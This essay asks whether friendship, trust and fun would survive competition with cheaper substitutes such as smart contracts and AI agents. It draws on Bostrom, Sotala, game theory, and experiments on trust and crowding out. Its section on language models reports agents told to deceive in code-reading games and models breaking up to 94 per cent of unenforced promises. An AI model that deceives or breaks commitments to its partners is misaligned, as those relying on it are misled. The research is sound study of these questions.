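# Friendship, trust and fun in a long-run future shaped by AI

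## The worry that efficiency could remove what people care about

People value friendship, trust and fun for their own sake. These feelings also have practical benefits. Friends help each other out of trouble, people who trust each other can trade without guards, and playful animals learn things that are useful later. Several writers on the long-run future worry that if something else provided these benefits more efficiently, competition would slowly favour minds that had lost the feelings, and that the result could be a rich, orderly and inventive world with little in it worth having. This worry involves ethics and evolutionary theory. Artificial intelligence is relevant because it offers both more efficient ways of providing the benefits and new kinds of mind for competition to select among.

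### Two pairs of traders

Suppose two traders have been friends for twenty years. One ships coffee across an ocean, the other pays when it arrives, and each delivers because neither could bear to let the other down. Two strangers trade the same coffee at the same prices using a smart contract, an agreement written as a program that carries out its own terms. The program holds the buyer's money and pays the seller when a sensor at the port registers the cargo, so neither side can hold back what it owes. If both pairs complete every deal for ten years, do the strangers lack anything that the friends have?

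Some of the differences are practical. The strangers have to trust whoever wrote the program instead of each other. The DAO, an investment fund built on smart contracts, showed this in 2016, when an attacker drained money from it through a flaw in the code (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). Friends can also improvise when something happens that no contract covers. But if the code is sound and nothing unforeseen occurs, the two pairs do equally well by any measure of trade, and the strangers may even be ahead, since they spend nothing on visits and long dinners. Anyone who still thinks the friends have something more must be counting the friendship itself, or part of it, such as the pleasure they take in each other's company.

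### Two meanings of "for its own sake"

Philosophers say that something has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about. Money is the standard example of something with instrumental value. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave the less obvious example of corporations and nation states. Most people grant these only instrumental value, because they have no consciousness beyond that of the people in them, and people don't grieve for a company that no longer serves anyone. A thing can have both kinds of value. A friend with a van is useful on moving day, but people also value their friends for their own sake.

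People often confuse two claims when they say friendship matters "for its own sake". The psychological claim is that an agent would go on wanting friendship even if it led to nothing further. The claim about value is that friendship is good in itself, so a world that loses it is worse in that respect even if everything else stays the same. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius made the psychological claim in an article on companion chatbots, collected by a wisdom research centre at the University of Chicago. Tiberius wrote that people value friendship with mutual care for its own sake and not only for what it gets them.

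Most people plainly seem to care about friendship and fun for their own sake, but that does not show that these things are valuable in themselves. Someone can care about a stamp collection for its own sake without the stamps making the universe any better, and a hermit with no interest in friends may be missing something good. The second claim needs a further philosophical premise, for instance that what people care about on reflection is the best available evidence of what is valuable. Writers on the future tend to move quickly from one claim to the other. Bostrom says that much of the meaning of human life "arguably" depends on enjoying such things as humour, love, art, friendship and sport for their own sake. He connects a fact about what people enjoy to a judgement of value with only the word "arguably".

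Caring about friendship also differs from finding friendly behaviour useful, even where the two look alike from outside. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a December 2025 talk, Millidge (2026) asked whether anything like human values would survive among many competing AI systems. One reader of the transcript objected that an agent who cooperates only because it benefits, whether from habit or fresh calculation, is not a real friend and will drop an ally once the benefit ends. By that standard the two strangers are not even distant friends, because the program stops them from cheating each other but gives neither a reason to mind if the other falls ill.

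### How a means becomes an end

Even if friendship evolved because allies were useful, people can care about it for its own sake, because the cause of a motive is different from its content. Natural selection favoured animals with motives such as hunger, lust and tenderness towards infants, which happened to lead to descendants in the surroundings of the time. The animals did not need to have the goal of leaving many descendants and work out how to achieve it. A built-in motive of this sort, which moves a mind without any calculation of its benefits, is called a drive. Its object is the meal, the lover or the child, not reproduction.

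Contraception shows that what people want can differ from the evolutionary reason they want it. Couples who use it enjoy sex while preventing the reproduction that explains why sex is enjoyable, and they feel no contradiction. Bostrom pointed out that people who wanted offspring as such would donate all the sperm or eggs they could, and hardly anybody does. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* notes that a mother's genes may explain why mothers love children at all, yet mothers also love adopted children, and they love their biological children for the children's own sake, not for the genes. Friendship fits the same pattern. If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, calls friendship "a distant echo of our need for allies".

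A drive's practical origin is no argument against its intrinsic value, but the drive may not last once it stops serving its original function. Bostrom describes human nature as in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people's dispositions fit surroundings that no longer exist. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a direct wish for descendants, or perhaps an instinctive aversion to birth control. People still enjoy sex that contraception has separated from reproduction partly because human evolution is slow.

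### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has led from simple replicators to conscious, cultured creatures. He describes two futures in which complexity and wealth keep growing but nearly everything of value disappears.

In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, technology has made it possible to scan a human brain and run it on a computer as an emulation that thinks and acts as the person would. Emulations copy themselves, and engineers eventually learn to isolate single mental abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. Competitive emulations then start buying services they used to perform for themselves. An emulation might rent arithmetic from one firm and language from another, and eventually leave its personal decisions to an "executive-module" that reads its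 goals and manages its affairs. Those that keep their own faculties are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they lose ground to the rest. In the end, there may be structures far more intricate than anything alive today, but no beings whose welfare matters. Bostrom's concern is the absence of consciousness, rather than the use of silicon, because nobody would be there to benefit from all that wealth.

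In the other future, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers are still conscious but have lost most of what makes consciousness worth having. Love, games, conversation and friendship were adaptive in the human past, but in future the adaptive behavior might be unbroken drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure. Bostrom calls agents who keep both consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake "eudaemonic agents", and the fear in both scenarios is that others outcompete them.

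The paper does not predict either outcome. It says there is no strong reason to assume that future competition will work this way and none to assume that it will not, and it asks for agnosticism where the Panglossian is confident. (It also argues that if this is the default course, only global coordination could change it.)

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* discussed both scenarios and added a laboratory analogy. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. The RNA no longer had to infect a cell or build a protein coat, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. According to Sotala, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220 after 74 generations.

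In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) mixed the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. After 20 minutes they used about a twelfth of the mixture to start the next tube, and they repeated the process, making 74 transfers in all. They shortened the interval in stages from 20 minutes to 5, so that the molecules that finished copying first would seed the next round. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83 per cent of its genome and was being copied 15 times as fast as the original.

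What survived was therefore 17 per cent of the starting length, which is several hundred bases and not 220. The 74 counts transfers, too, and the RNA had to multiply about twelvefold between one transfer and the next just to hold its level, so many more than 74 rounds of copying must have taken place. Sotala did not invent the popular numbers. The review *Viruses and Evolution* has 4,217 nucleotides falling to 218 in 74 generations. (A different small RNA, which researchers sequenced later in work with the same enzyme, is 218 nucleotides long, and that may be where the figure comes from.)

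The corrected experiment still supports Sotala's point, within limits. The virus carried instructions for part of its own copying machinery, but it could lose them because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Longer strands also took longer to copy. Under these conditions, strong selection can quickly remove a part that slows copying and does nothing useful. But the RNA kept whatever the enzyme needed to recognise it, and it had no way to succeed in the tube except by being copied. One reader of Sotala's essay recalled Tierra, a simulated world where self-copying programs shrank in much the same way, and remarked that there is no value to lose where there is nothing to do but reproduce. The experiment can't show whether friendship is like the discarded genes or like the part that the enzyme recognises.

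Sotala's wider claim is that human beings occupy a small region in the space of possible minds and that various constraints hold them there. The essay lists six that technology could loosen, in roughly increasing order of severity:

- people cannot work out the best way to satisfy all their desires and then follow it without fail;
- their minds are separate;
- they cannot rewrite what they want;
- they cannot build superintelligent machines, some of which might win out precisely because they had no regard for human life;
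- they cannot hand all their thinking over to unconscious programs;
- they cannot copy the best workers at will.

The last two come from Bostrom. For friendship, the separateness of minds may matter most, because two people who have merged into one can no longer be friends. Sotala expected every attempt to protect these things to fail. Some readers were less pessimistic. One noted that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction, and that whatever comes next might be better by its own standards.

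### The argument in premises

Put together, the worry runs as follows.

1. The drives behind friendship, trust and fun evolved because they did practical work, such as holding alliances together, keeping promises and prompting exploration.
2. Substitutes, meaning institutions or technologies that do this work without the drive, can do it more cheaply.
3. Competition removes costly drives that no longer pay.
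4. The drives, or what they make possible, have a value that the substitutes lack.

It follows that a well-coordinated future could be much poorer than the present, however much it produced.

The version of this argument that contrasts friends with smart contracts is a reconstruction, pieced together from several writers. Bostrom comes closest to holding all four premises, but he writes about consciousness, play and display, and says little about promises. The other parts of the argument come from people who were often arguing for something else.

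The claim about origins has the most support. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) reviews the economist's theory that emotions act as commitment devices. Guilt stops people from cheating when they calculate that cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they calculate that punishing isn't worth it. Nicholas Christakis, writing in The Atlantic (2019), counts love, friendship, cooperation and teaching among capacities that humans evolved over hundreds of thousands of years and that look much the same all over the world. Millidge traces affection to reciprocity, play and curiosity to exploration, and anger and envy to the punishment of defectors. These are reasonable accounts of what the drives are for, but the argument needs a stronger claim, because if friendship serves several functions, replacing one of them would not leave it without a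 use.

The law review article *Utopia?* names smart contracts and partly autonomous virtual organisations as technological replacements for institutions that lower the cost of doing business, such as property law and the firm. The article's claim is about institutions, and the reconstruction extends it to feelings. Bostrom suggests that dancing, joking and poetry may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake signals of hidden qualities. An auditing firm that could inspect those qualities directly might do the same job for less, much as lenders already prefer a bank statement to a Rolex. Morton's *Making machines rage, love, and cry with cryptography* deals with feelings more directly. It describes a theory in which tears are a credible request for help and anger is a credible threat to fight. Morton suggests that AI systems could make commitments of that kind with zero-knowledge proofs, which use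 cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else. Morton offers this as a way for AI systems to cooperate with people, not as a warning. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the general point that explicit reasoning could in principle do much of what humans do by feeling, just as a robot arm works perfectly well without blood.

Bostrom and Sotala supply the premise about competition, but the closest anyone comes to applying it to cooperation is an aside in Millidge's talk. Millidge suggests that AI systems might be able to read each other's thoughts so well that deception becomes hopeless. They would then cooperate extremely well, and many human values would "kind of disappear, although maybe this is good". Most of the talk supports the opposite view, that competition produces cooperation and recognisable values. The aside also explains only how a drive could stop being useful. Competition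 would remove the drive only if keeping it were a disadvantage, as extra length was for the RNA. The coffee traders' dinners are a disadvantage of that kind, and so is a friend's willingness to stay with a supplier who has become slow.

The remaining premise, the fourth, is about value, and no finding about evolution or contracts can establish it. Scientific American's *Algorithm and Blues* asserts directly that a world using smart technology to minimise the burdens of being human would lose much of what matters about being human. Bostrom assumes the premise for friendship and play. Millidge's "maybe this is good" is a reason for caution, because envy is on the same list of evolved drives as affection. Perfect monitoring could remove the need for envy just as easily, and few people would miss it. Anyone defending the premise therefore has to defend it separately for each drive.

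## Trust, and the contracts and machines that can replace it

Trust has more obvious substitutes than friendship or fun. People have long used locks, deposits and courts to deal with others they had no reason to trust, and software now serves some of the same purposes more cheaply. Whether people lose anything by replacing trust depends on what trust is and how much of its role a contract can fill.

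### Trust, reliance and confidence

According to a well-known story, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours set their clocks by it. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* shaped much of the later discussion, pointed out that if Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have felt disappointed but not betrayed. They relied on his habits without trusting him. Nissenbaum's *Can Trust be Secured Online?* quotes Baier's definition of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People who trust someone put something they care about in that person's power and count on that person's goodwill to keep it safe.

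Danaher and Sætra (2022), in *Technology and moral change*, add that trustworthiness is a good quality, whereas reliability need not be, since somebody can be reliably bad. They also note that trust need not be based on goodwill, because people also trust those who stick to principles such as honesty. A kind lie may strengthen trust in the liar's goodwill while weakening trust in their integrity.

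Philosophers disagree about whether trust is mainly a feeling or mainly a judgement. In a 1996 article, Karen Jones described it as an emotional attitude of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, combined with an expectation that the thought of being counted on will move that person. This optimism affects how people interpret events. When a trusted friend fails to turn up, they think of a missed train before a snub. The political scientist Russell Hardin left the feeling out and called trust "encapsulated interest", meaning that one person trusts another because the other has a reason to take the first person's interests into account, usually a wish to keep the relationship going.

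Donath (2021), in the draft book chapter *Is Trust Obsolete?*, restores feeling to the definition of trust, using Hardin's favourite example, from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel repeatedly lends money to a merchant in secret, and each time the merchant returns it with a share of the profits. When the officer learns of a transfer to another post and asks for the last loan back, the merchant denies all knowledge of it. By Hardin's definition the two had a relationship of trust, but Donath thinks they never did, because the merchant had no feeling for the officer that could outlast the profits.

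Donath uses "confidence" for the broader expectation that other people will behave as needed, and describes three ways to get it. Someone leaving home for the day can fit deadbolts and window bars, install an alarm that calls the police, or trust the neighbours. The deadbolts and bars are constraints, which make burglary impossible. The alarm brings the risk of a sanction, which makes burglary unprofitable. This works only if burglars know about the alarm and expect to be caught, so sanctions usually come with surveillance.

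Donath hitch-hiked as a teenager, though never alone. When a car stopped, Donath had a few seconds to judge the driver, and some of the rides were frightening. Today Donath gets into strangers' cars alone at any hour, because a ride-hailing company knows who both people are and where the car is. Passengers are now so inattentive that companies have to remind them to check the number plate, and some have got into the wrong car. They have more confidence than hitch-hikers did, but almost none of it depends on trusting the driver. Most of the conversation has gone too, since hitch-hikers talk to their drivers and app passengers mostly look at their phones.

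### One exchange between strangers

A simple game shows what each route to confidence does. Suppose two traders who will never meet again swap sealed crates. Each can pack the promised goods (cooperate) or gravel (defect). If both cooperate, each gains 3. If both defect, each gains 1. If only one defects, the defector gains 5 and the other gains 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, a trader who defects gains 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two traders who care only about their own payoff will therefore both defect and gain 1 each, though they could have gained 3 each by cooperating.

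A constraint, such as a rule that both crates stay open until the swap, would remove the option of sending gravel. Sanctions and guilt both leave the option in place but change its payoff in different ways. The table gives one trader's payoff for a deposit of 3 and for guilt that feels as bad as losing 3.

| What the trader does | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
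| Defects, no safeguard | 5 | 1 |
| Defects and forfeits a deposit of 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Defects and feels guilt of 3 at betraying a cooperator | 2 | 1 |

Any deposit above 2 makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other trader does, so neither trader needs to judge the other's character. Defecting gains a trader 2 if the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if the other defects (1 instead of 0), so losing the deposit outweighs either gain.

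Guilt above 2 also makes it better to cooperate with a cooperator. But most people feel little guilt about failing to deliver to someone who has cheated them, so defecting is still better against a defector. The game now has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each trader has to guess what the other will do. If cheating a cooperator causes guilt of G, and the other trader cooperates with probability p, the average payoff is 3p for cooperating and p(5 − G) + (1 − p) for defecting. Cooperating is better when p is greater than 1/(G − 1), which means above 1/2 for guilt of 3 and above 1/4 for guilt of 5. However strong the guilt, a trader still needs some trust that the other will cooperate, whereas the deposit makes that trust unnecessary.

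### Why guilt could pay

Robert Frank's theory of emotions as commitment devices explains how guilt could benefit people who feel it, even though it takes away the chance of earning 5 by cheating. Their guilt works like a deposit they would lose if they cheated. If others can recognise such people, perhaps from a blush or a tone of voice that is hard to fake, they will choose them as partners. The honest then trade with one another and earn 3, while the cheats can trade only with other cheats and earn 1.

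Recognising honest people takes effort, and in Frank's model this lets some cheats survive. Suppose that checking a partner's character is always accurate but reduces a trader's payoff by half a point. An honest trader who checks earns 2.5, and one who trades with anybody earns, on average, 3 times the share of honest people in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while fewer than five people in six are honest. Above that level, honest traders stop checking and cheats multiply. Cheats lose out when the honest share is lower, because honest traders check again, so the population settles at about five in six. If checking reduced the payoff by only a tenth of a point, the honest share would rise to 29 in 30.

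Cheaper information about character would therefore help guilt to spread. With a cheap deposit, guilt would make no difference, because everyone would cooperate and earn 3 whether or not they felt it.

Repeated dealings can also replace guilt. Suppose the traders meet repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other cheats, then defects forever. A trader who cheats gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round counts for a fraction w of the one before, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w), which is at least as much as the gain when w is one half or more. Here w can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be a next round. Even then, two traders who always defect have no reason to stop, so somebody has to expect cooperation at the start.

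This is close to trust as Hardin described it, but it can fail if both traders know which round is the last. Neither loses anything by cheating in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dostoevsky's officer did well for years, but when the transfer made one loan the last, the merchant kept the money, which a merchant capable of guilt would have repaid.

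### How a smart contract carries itself out

The computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo introduced the idea of smart contracts in the 1990s and described the vending machine as a primitive ancestor. The machine takes coins, releases a drink, and is built so that breaking into it costs more than the coins inside are worth.

1. The traders write their terms as a program, for instance "return both deposits if both crates pass inspection by Friday, and keep the deposit of anyone whose crate fails".
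2. They put the program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold in identical copies, so that neither trader can alter it alone.
3. Each pays a deposit into the program. The money is now in escrow, which means that neither can withdraw it except as the code allows.
4. An outside source, which programmers call an oracle, reports what happened to the crates. It may be a sensor, a delivery company's database or an inspector. The blockchain has no other way of registering events in a warehouse.
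5. The computers run the program on that report and transfer the money.

Levy (2017) explains in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* that when one party fails to deliver on an ordinary contract, the other has to document the harm, show who was responsible, perhaps go to court and then collect the damages. A smart contract combines making the agreement with enforcing it. Levy thinks this could help people who can't afford a lawsuit or whose courts are slow or corrupt.

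The scheme depends on the accuracy of the oracle's reports. Suppose the sensor catches 90 per cent of gravel crates but also rejects 10 per cent of honest ones. An honest trader risks the deposit too, so cheating raises the chance of losing it by only 80 percentage points, and the deposit has to exceed 2.5 instead of 2. At a deposit of 2.5, honest traders lose a quarter of a point on average to false alarms. A deposit can work only if the sensor flags cheats more often than honest traders. If one trader can bribe the inspector, the other again has to trust either that trader or the inspector.

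### Programs that read each other

Deposits change what a cheat gains. Computer scientists have also studied a method that keeps the payoffs the same but gives each side proof of what the other will do. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by replacing their own.

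The simplest program of this kind cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will cooperate even in a single game, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program will defect against a copy whose code differs by one irrelevant comment. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

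In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoid both problems with a program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though it might seem that each would wait for the other and both would defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

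- By design, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
- So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
- Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, says that whenever a proof system can show "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X itself.
- The system can show this for "A and B", so it proves "A and B". Both programs find their proof and cooperate.

In the guilt version of the game, each trader had to believe that the other would probably cooperate. Here a proof replaces that belief. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates, earning 5 instead of 3. PrudentBot is dependable toward any partner that could retaliate, but its cooperation does not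 come from goodwill.

Proofs of this kind work for specially designed programs, but not for ordinary software. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programmers could submit any code and each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models have made reading other programs much easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers had scrambled every name in the code. They then had one model write programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some versions of the model were told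 to avoid deception and others to use it where it helped. Being able to read the other side's code did not by itself favour honesty. When the researchers simulated competition between the types, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score took over.

Glass replaced the code with strategies written in ordinary English. A language model read both players' documents and worked out whether the player with the money would split it or keep it all. Of nine strategies, the one that always kept the money came last. The one that always shared came eighth, because several others took advantage of it or punished it for subsidising cheats. The best strategy shared with exactly those who would share with it. The ranking might not hold elsewhere, because Glass wrote the nine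 strategies and receiving one share in this game made up for giving about five. Using English also creates a new weakness, because much of a strategy's score depends on how others interpret it, and a decent strategy can lose a lot if it is badly worded.

### AI agents that bargain

Most trade involves finding a partner, haggling, drafting terms and checking that the other side keeps to them, rather than proofs or published strategies. Economists call the costs of these tasks transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents acting for buyers and sellers could do these tasks at very little cost. (The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist partly because using markets is costly.) Deals too small to be worth anyone's time would then become possible. For instance, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*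 (2026) proposes that software agents negotiate licences between AI companies and individual artists, who now have no practical way to bargain.

Small trials already exist. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market for employees in its San Francisco office, with its Claude models acting for both buyers and sellers. The agents closed 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

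*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement more directly. Two copies of a language model crossed a board of coloured squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each step. Each had chips of mostly one colour, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to spend chips on each other's later steps, but nothing enforced these promises. The six models tested broke an average of 32 per cent of them, with individual rates ranging from 1 to 94 per cent.

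The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. When software turned the agreement into code and carried it out automatically, the pair's joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. When the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model judged what it covered, both reached the goal only 46 per cent of the time, which was worse than having no contract. Agents with these contracts seemed to assume that the agreement had settled everything, and they made fewer of the extra deals they still needed. All six models date from 2025 and are well behind today's best, so the scores matter less than the general finding that agents without much of a conscience did better when code enforced their agreements.

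Making negotiation easier doesn't help if nothing enforces the agreement. Even if the two traders could negotiate effortlessly, cheating would still earn 5 instead of 3. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this argument about companies that replace workers with AI. Each company's automation harms other companies through the market for their products, and all of them would gain if they all automated less. But however easily they could negotiate an agreement, each would still have a reason to break it, and with many companies involved, nobody could keep them all to it.

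Somebody who sends an AI agent to bargain doesn't have to trust the seller as much, but does have to trust the agent. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that customers can't tell whether an agent got the best offer or had an incentive to push sponsored products. In Project Deal, people represented by a stronger model got better prices, and sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item on average. The people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage, as VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists other problems with automation, including model errors, failures of the software that connects agents, and gaps in the records that auditors need. Blockchains also require trust in whoever builds or runs them, just as the coffee-trading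 strangers had to trust their programmer. Danaher and Sætra note that trust may simply move from banks to the people who control the new system.

### What a finished contract leaves out

A program can respond only to events that its programmers anticipated. Wyse and colleagues expect coded contracts to do less well in volatile settings for this reason. Levy mentions traders who lose the secret key to their money in a fire, and contracts that both sides signed under the same mistaken belief. Courts can deal with such cases afterwards, whereas smart contracts rely almost entirely on prevention. After the theft from The DAO, a fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, the Ethereum community resorted to changing the blockchain's own code, in effect using human judgement to overrule the contract.

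Levy's more interesting objection is that people often want their contracts to be incomplete. In a 1963 study, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen and found that they deliberately left many terms vague, even when a lot of money was at stake. They expected to keep dealing with one another and preferred to sort out problems as they came up. Macaulay wrote that insisting on detail "indicates a lack of trust and blunts the demands of friendship". Levy grants that business contracts have probably become more thorough since then, but cites later research that found personal relations were still central to long-term trade.

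People also sign terms that they know a court may not enforce. Some couples put a penalty for infidelity into a marriage contract to make clear what they expect of each other. People who could enforce a contract often choose not to. A landlord may let a good tenant pay late, and the tenant will remember it. By contrast, some American lenders have fitted cars with devices that disable the engine as soon as the borrower misses a payment.

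Better design could fix part of this. A programmer could give the landlord a button for waiving a late fee, and a lender can still send the money back. Leaving a term open is harder, because code has to do something definite in every case it covers. The vague contracts in the experiment by Wyse and colleagues failed, while the ones Macaulay studied often succeeded. One likely reason is that the businessmen could rely on their relationship when the contract was unclear, whereas the AI agents played a single game and had no relationship. Vague terms are useful mainly to people who already trust each other, so a smart contract is a good substitute between strangers but a poor one in the dealings where trust is strongest.

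### Does trust matter beyond the confidence it gives?

Donath thinks that trust is valuable as an end in itself, even when the code is sound, the sensor accurate and the future predictable, and appeals to how trust feels. Being handed the keys to a friend's house feels different from getting a letter from a credit card company about a higher limit, even if the limit is more useful. People who have hitch-hiked across continents describe finding trust with a stranger as one of the most meaningful parts of the journey.

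Danaher and Sætra argue that trust is valuable because trusting people shows respect for their honesty and competence, and for their standing as moral equals. Relying on a machine can bring many of the same practical benefits, but it doesn't show respect to anyone. They add that trusting someone might come to mean more as it becomes rarer, because a person who does so when a machine would do has clearly chosen to.

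The crate game suggests a further loss. When a deposit above 2 is at stake, a trader who would feel terrible about cheating and a trader who would feel nothing both send the goods, so neither learns anything about the other. Without the deposit, an honest delivery is evidence of character. Nissenbaum, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, argues that trust can grow only where the other person had a real chance to betray it. People can feel safe beside a violent psychopath in shackles, but they can't come to trust him that way. (Whether penalties and monitoring also weaken goodwill that already exists is a question for experiments.)

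The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Nissenbaum quotes, saw no loss here. He called trust "merely an imperfect substitute for information", which people can do without if they have the information. This is convincing about risk, since nobody wants a friend's loyalty to be uncertain just so that trusting them will mean something. But perfect knowledge of a friend's character would reveal their goodwill, which most people would still value, while perfect knowledge that a deposit will keep a stranger honest reveals no goodwill. So the best case for the intrinsic value of trust rests on the goodwill it responds to and the respect it shows, not on the risk.

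Donath gives the harms of trust nearly as much space as its benefits. People judge character badly. In one study Donath mentions, people rated psychopaths as more trustworthy than other people. Donath also describes a woman who won close friends with her warm manner, then cheated them out of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some forgave her and lost money again. A deposit would have protected the victims much better than their instincts did.

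Even well-placed trust can be unfair to outsiders. People tend to trust those who resemble them, so jobs and loans that depend on trust go to members of the same religion, race or family. Trust is morally neutral. Mafia families depend on it, as did the Underground Railroad, which helped people escape from slavery in the United States. Shopkeepers once gave credit only to customers they had come to know, which could take a long time. Now a newcomer with a bank card can buy groceries on the first day.

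These objections count mostly against making people earn trust before they can get a loan, a job or a safe ride home. They don't show that trust between people who have chosen each other is worth any less. Donath would like technology to supplement trust instead of replacing it, but adds that people will have to make an extra social effort to maintain trusting relationships. The coffee traders had a business reason to make that effort when every delivery was a risk, but with a sound contract they would have to make it for its own sake.

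## What experiments show when enforcement is added to trust

A sound contract gives two traders less need to trust each other, and it might also make them less trusting or less trustworthy people. Economists and psychologists say that payments, penalties or monitoring "crowd out" a motive such as trust or goodwill when they weaken it, and "crowd in" the motive when they strengthen it. If substitutes for trust crowd it out, people could lose much of their feeling of trust within their own lifetimes, before competition had selected among any minds.

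People may behave worse after a new penalty because they care less than before, which is called crowding out. Or they may care as much as before but have learned something, such as that the penalty is small or that the other side expects them to cheat. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over which of the two happened.

### Bosses who set a minimum

In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment called "The Hidden Costs of Control." A student playing a worker had 120 points, each worth money, and could give some to a student playing a boss, who started with none. The boss received two points for each one the worker gave. The boss could either set a minimum or let the worker give any amount. Selfish workers give exactly the minimum, or nothing if there isn't one, so a boss who expects selfishness should always set one.

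Workers were more generous than that, and many became less generous under control. When the boss could require at least 10 points, they gave 23 on average if left free and 17.5 if the boss imposed the minimum. A minimum of 5 cut the average more, from about 25 to about 12. Only a minimum of 20 raised it, from about 17 to about 25. Falk and Kosfeld concluded that workers took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

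Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 subjects. Control again made some workers less generous, but usually not by enough to cancel what the boss gained from the minimum. The researchers then paid another 228 subjects a flat fee whatever they chose, and the loss in generosity outweighed the boss's gain. This is probably because being generous lost them no money, so workers were more generous without control and had more generosity to withdraw.

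How people react also depends on who makes the rule. Kessler and Leider found that a minimum often did no harm when both sides had agreed to it and had also informally agreed on what to do. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of this research, reports that legal rules tend to reduce people's motivation to trust when an experimenter or one powerful player imposes them, but tend to increase cooperation when the players adopt them by referendum. Two traders who both choose a smart contract are more like players who vote for a rule than like a worker whose boss imposes one.

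### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents who came more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, which a babysitter earned in 30 to 40 minutes. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

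| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The popular explanation is that the fine led parents to see the teacher's waiting as a service they were paying for rather than a favour. On this account, they stopped feeling guilty about being late, and the guilt did not return when the fine was removed.

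Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which the fine removed parents' fear of a worse penalty but did not change their consciences. The parents' contract gave the closing time but no consequence for missing it, so parents who were often late had to worry that the centre might do something serious, such as excluding the child. On this account, the small fine gave them reason to think it was the worst the centre would do. They tested this by coming late more often over three or four weeks, and nothing else happened. Removing the fine could not bring back the old uncertainty.

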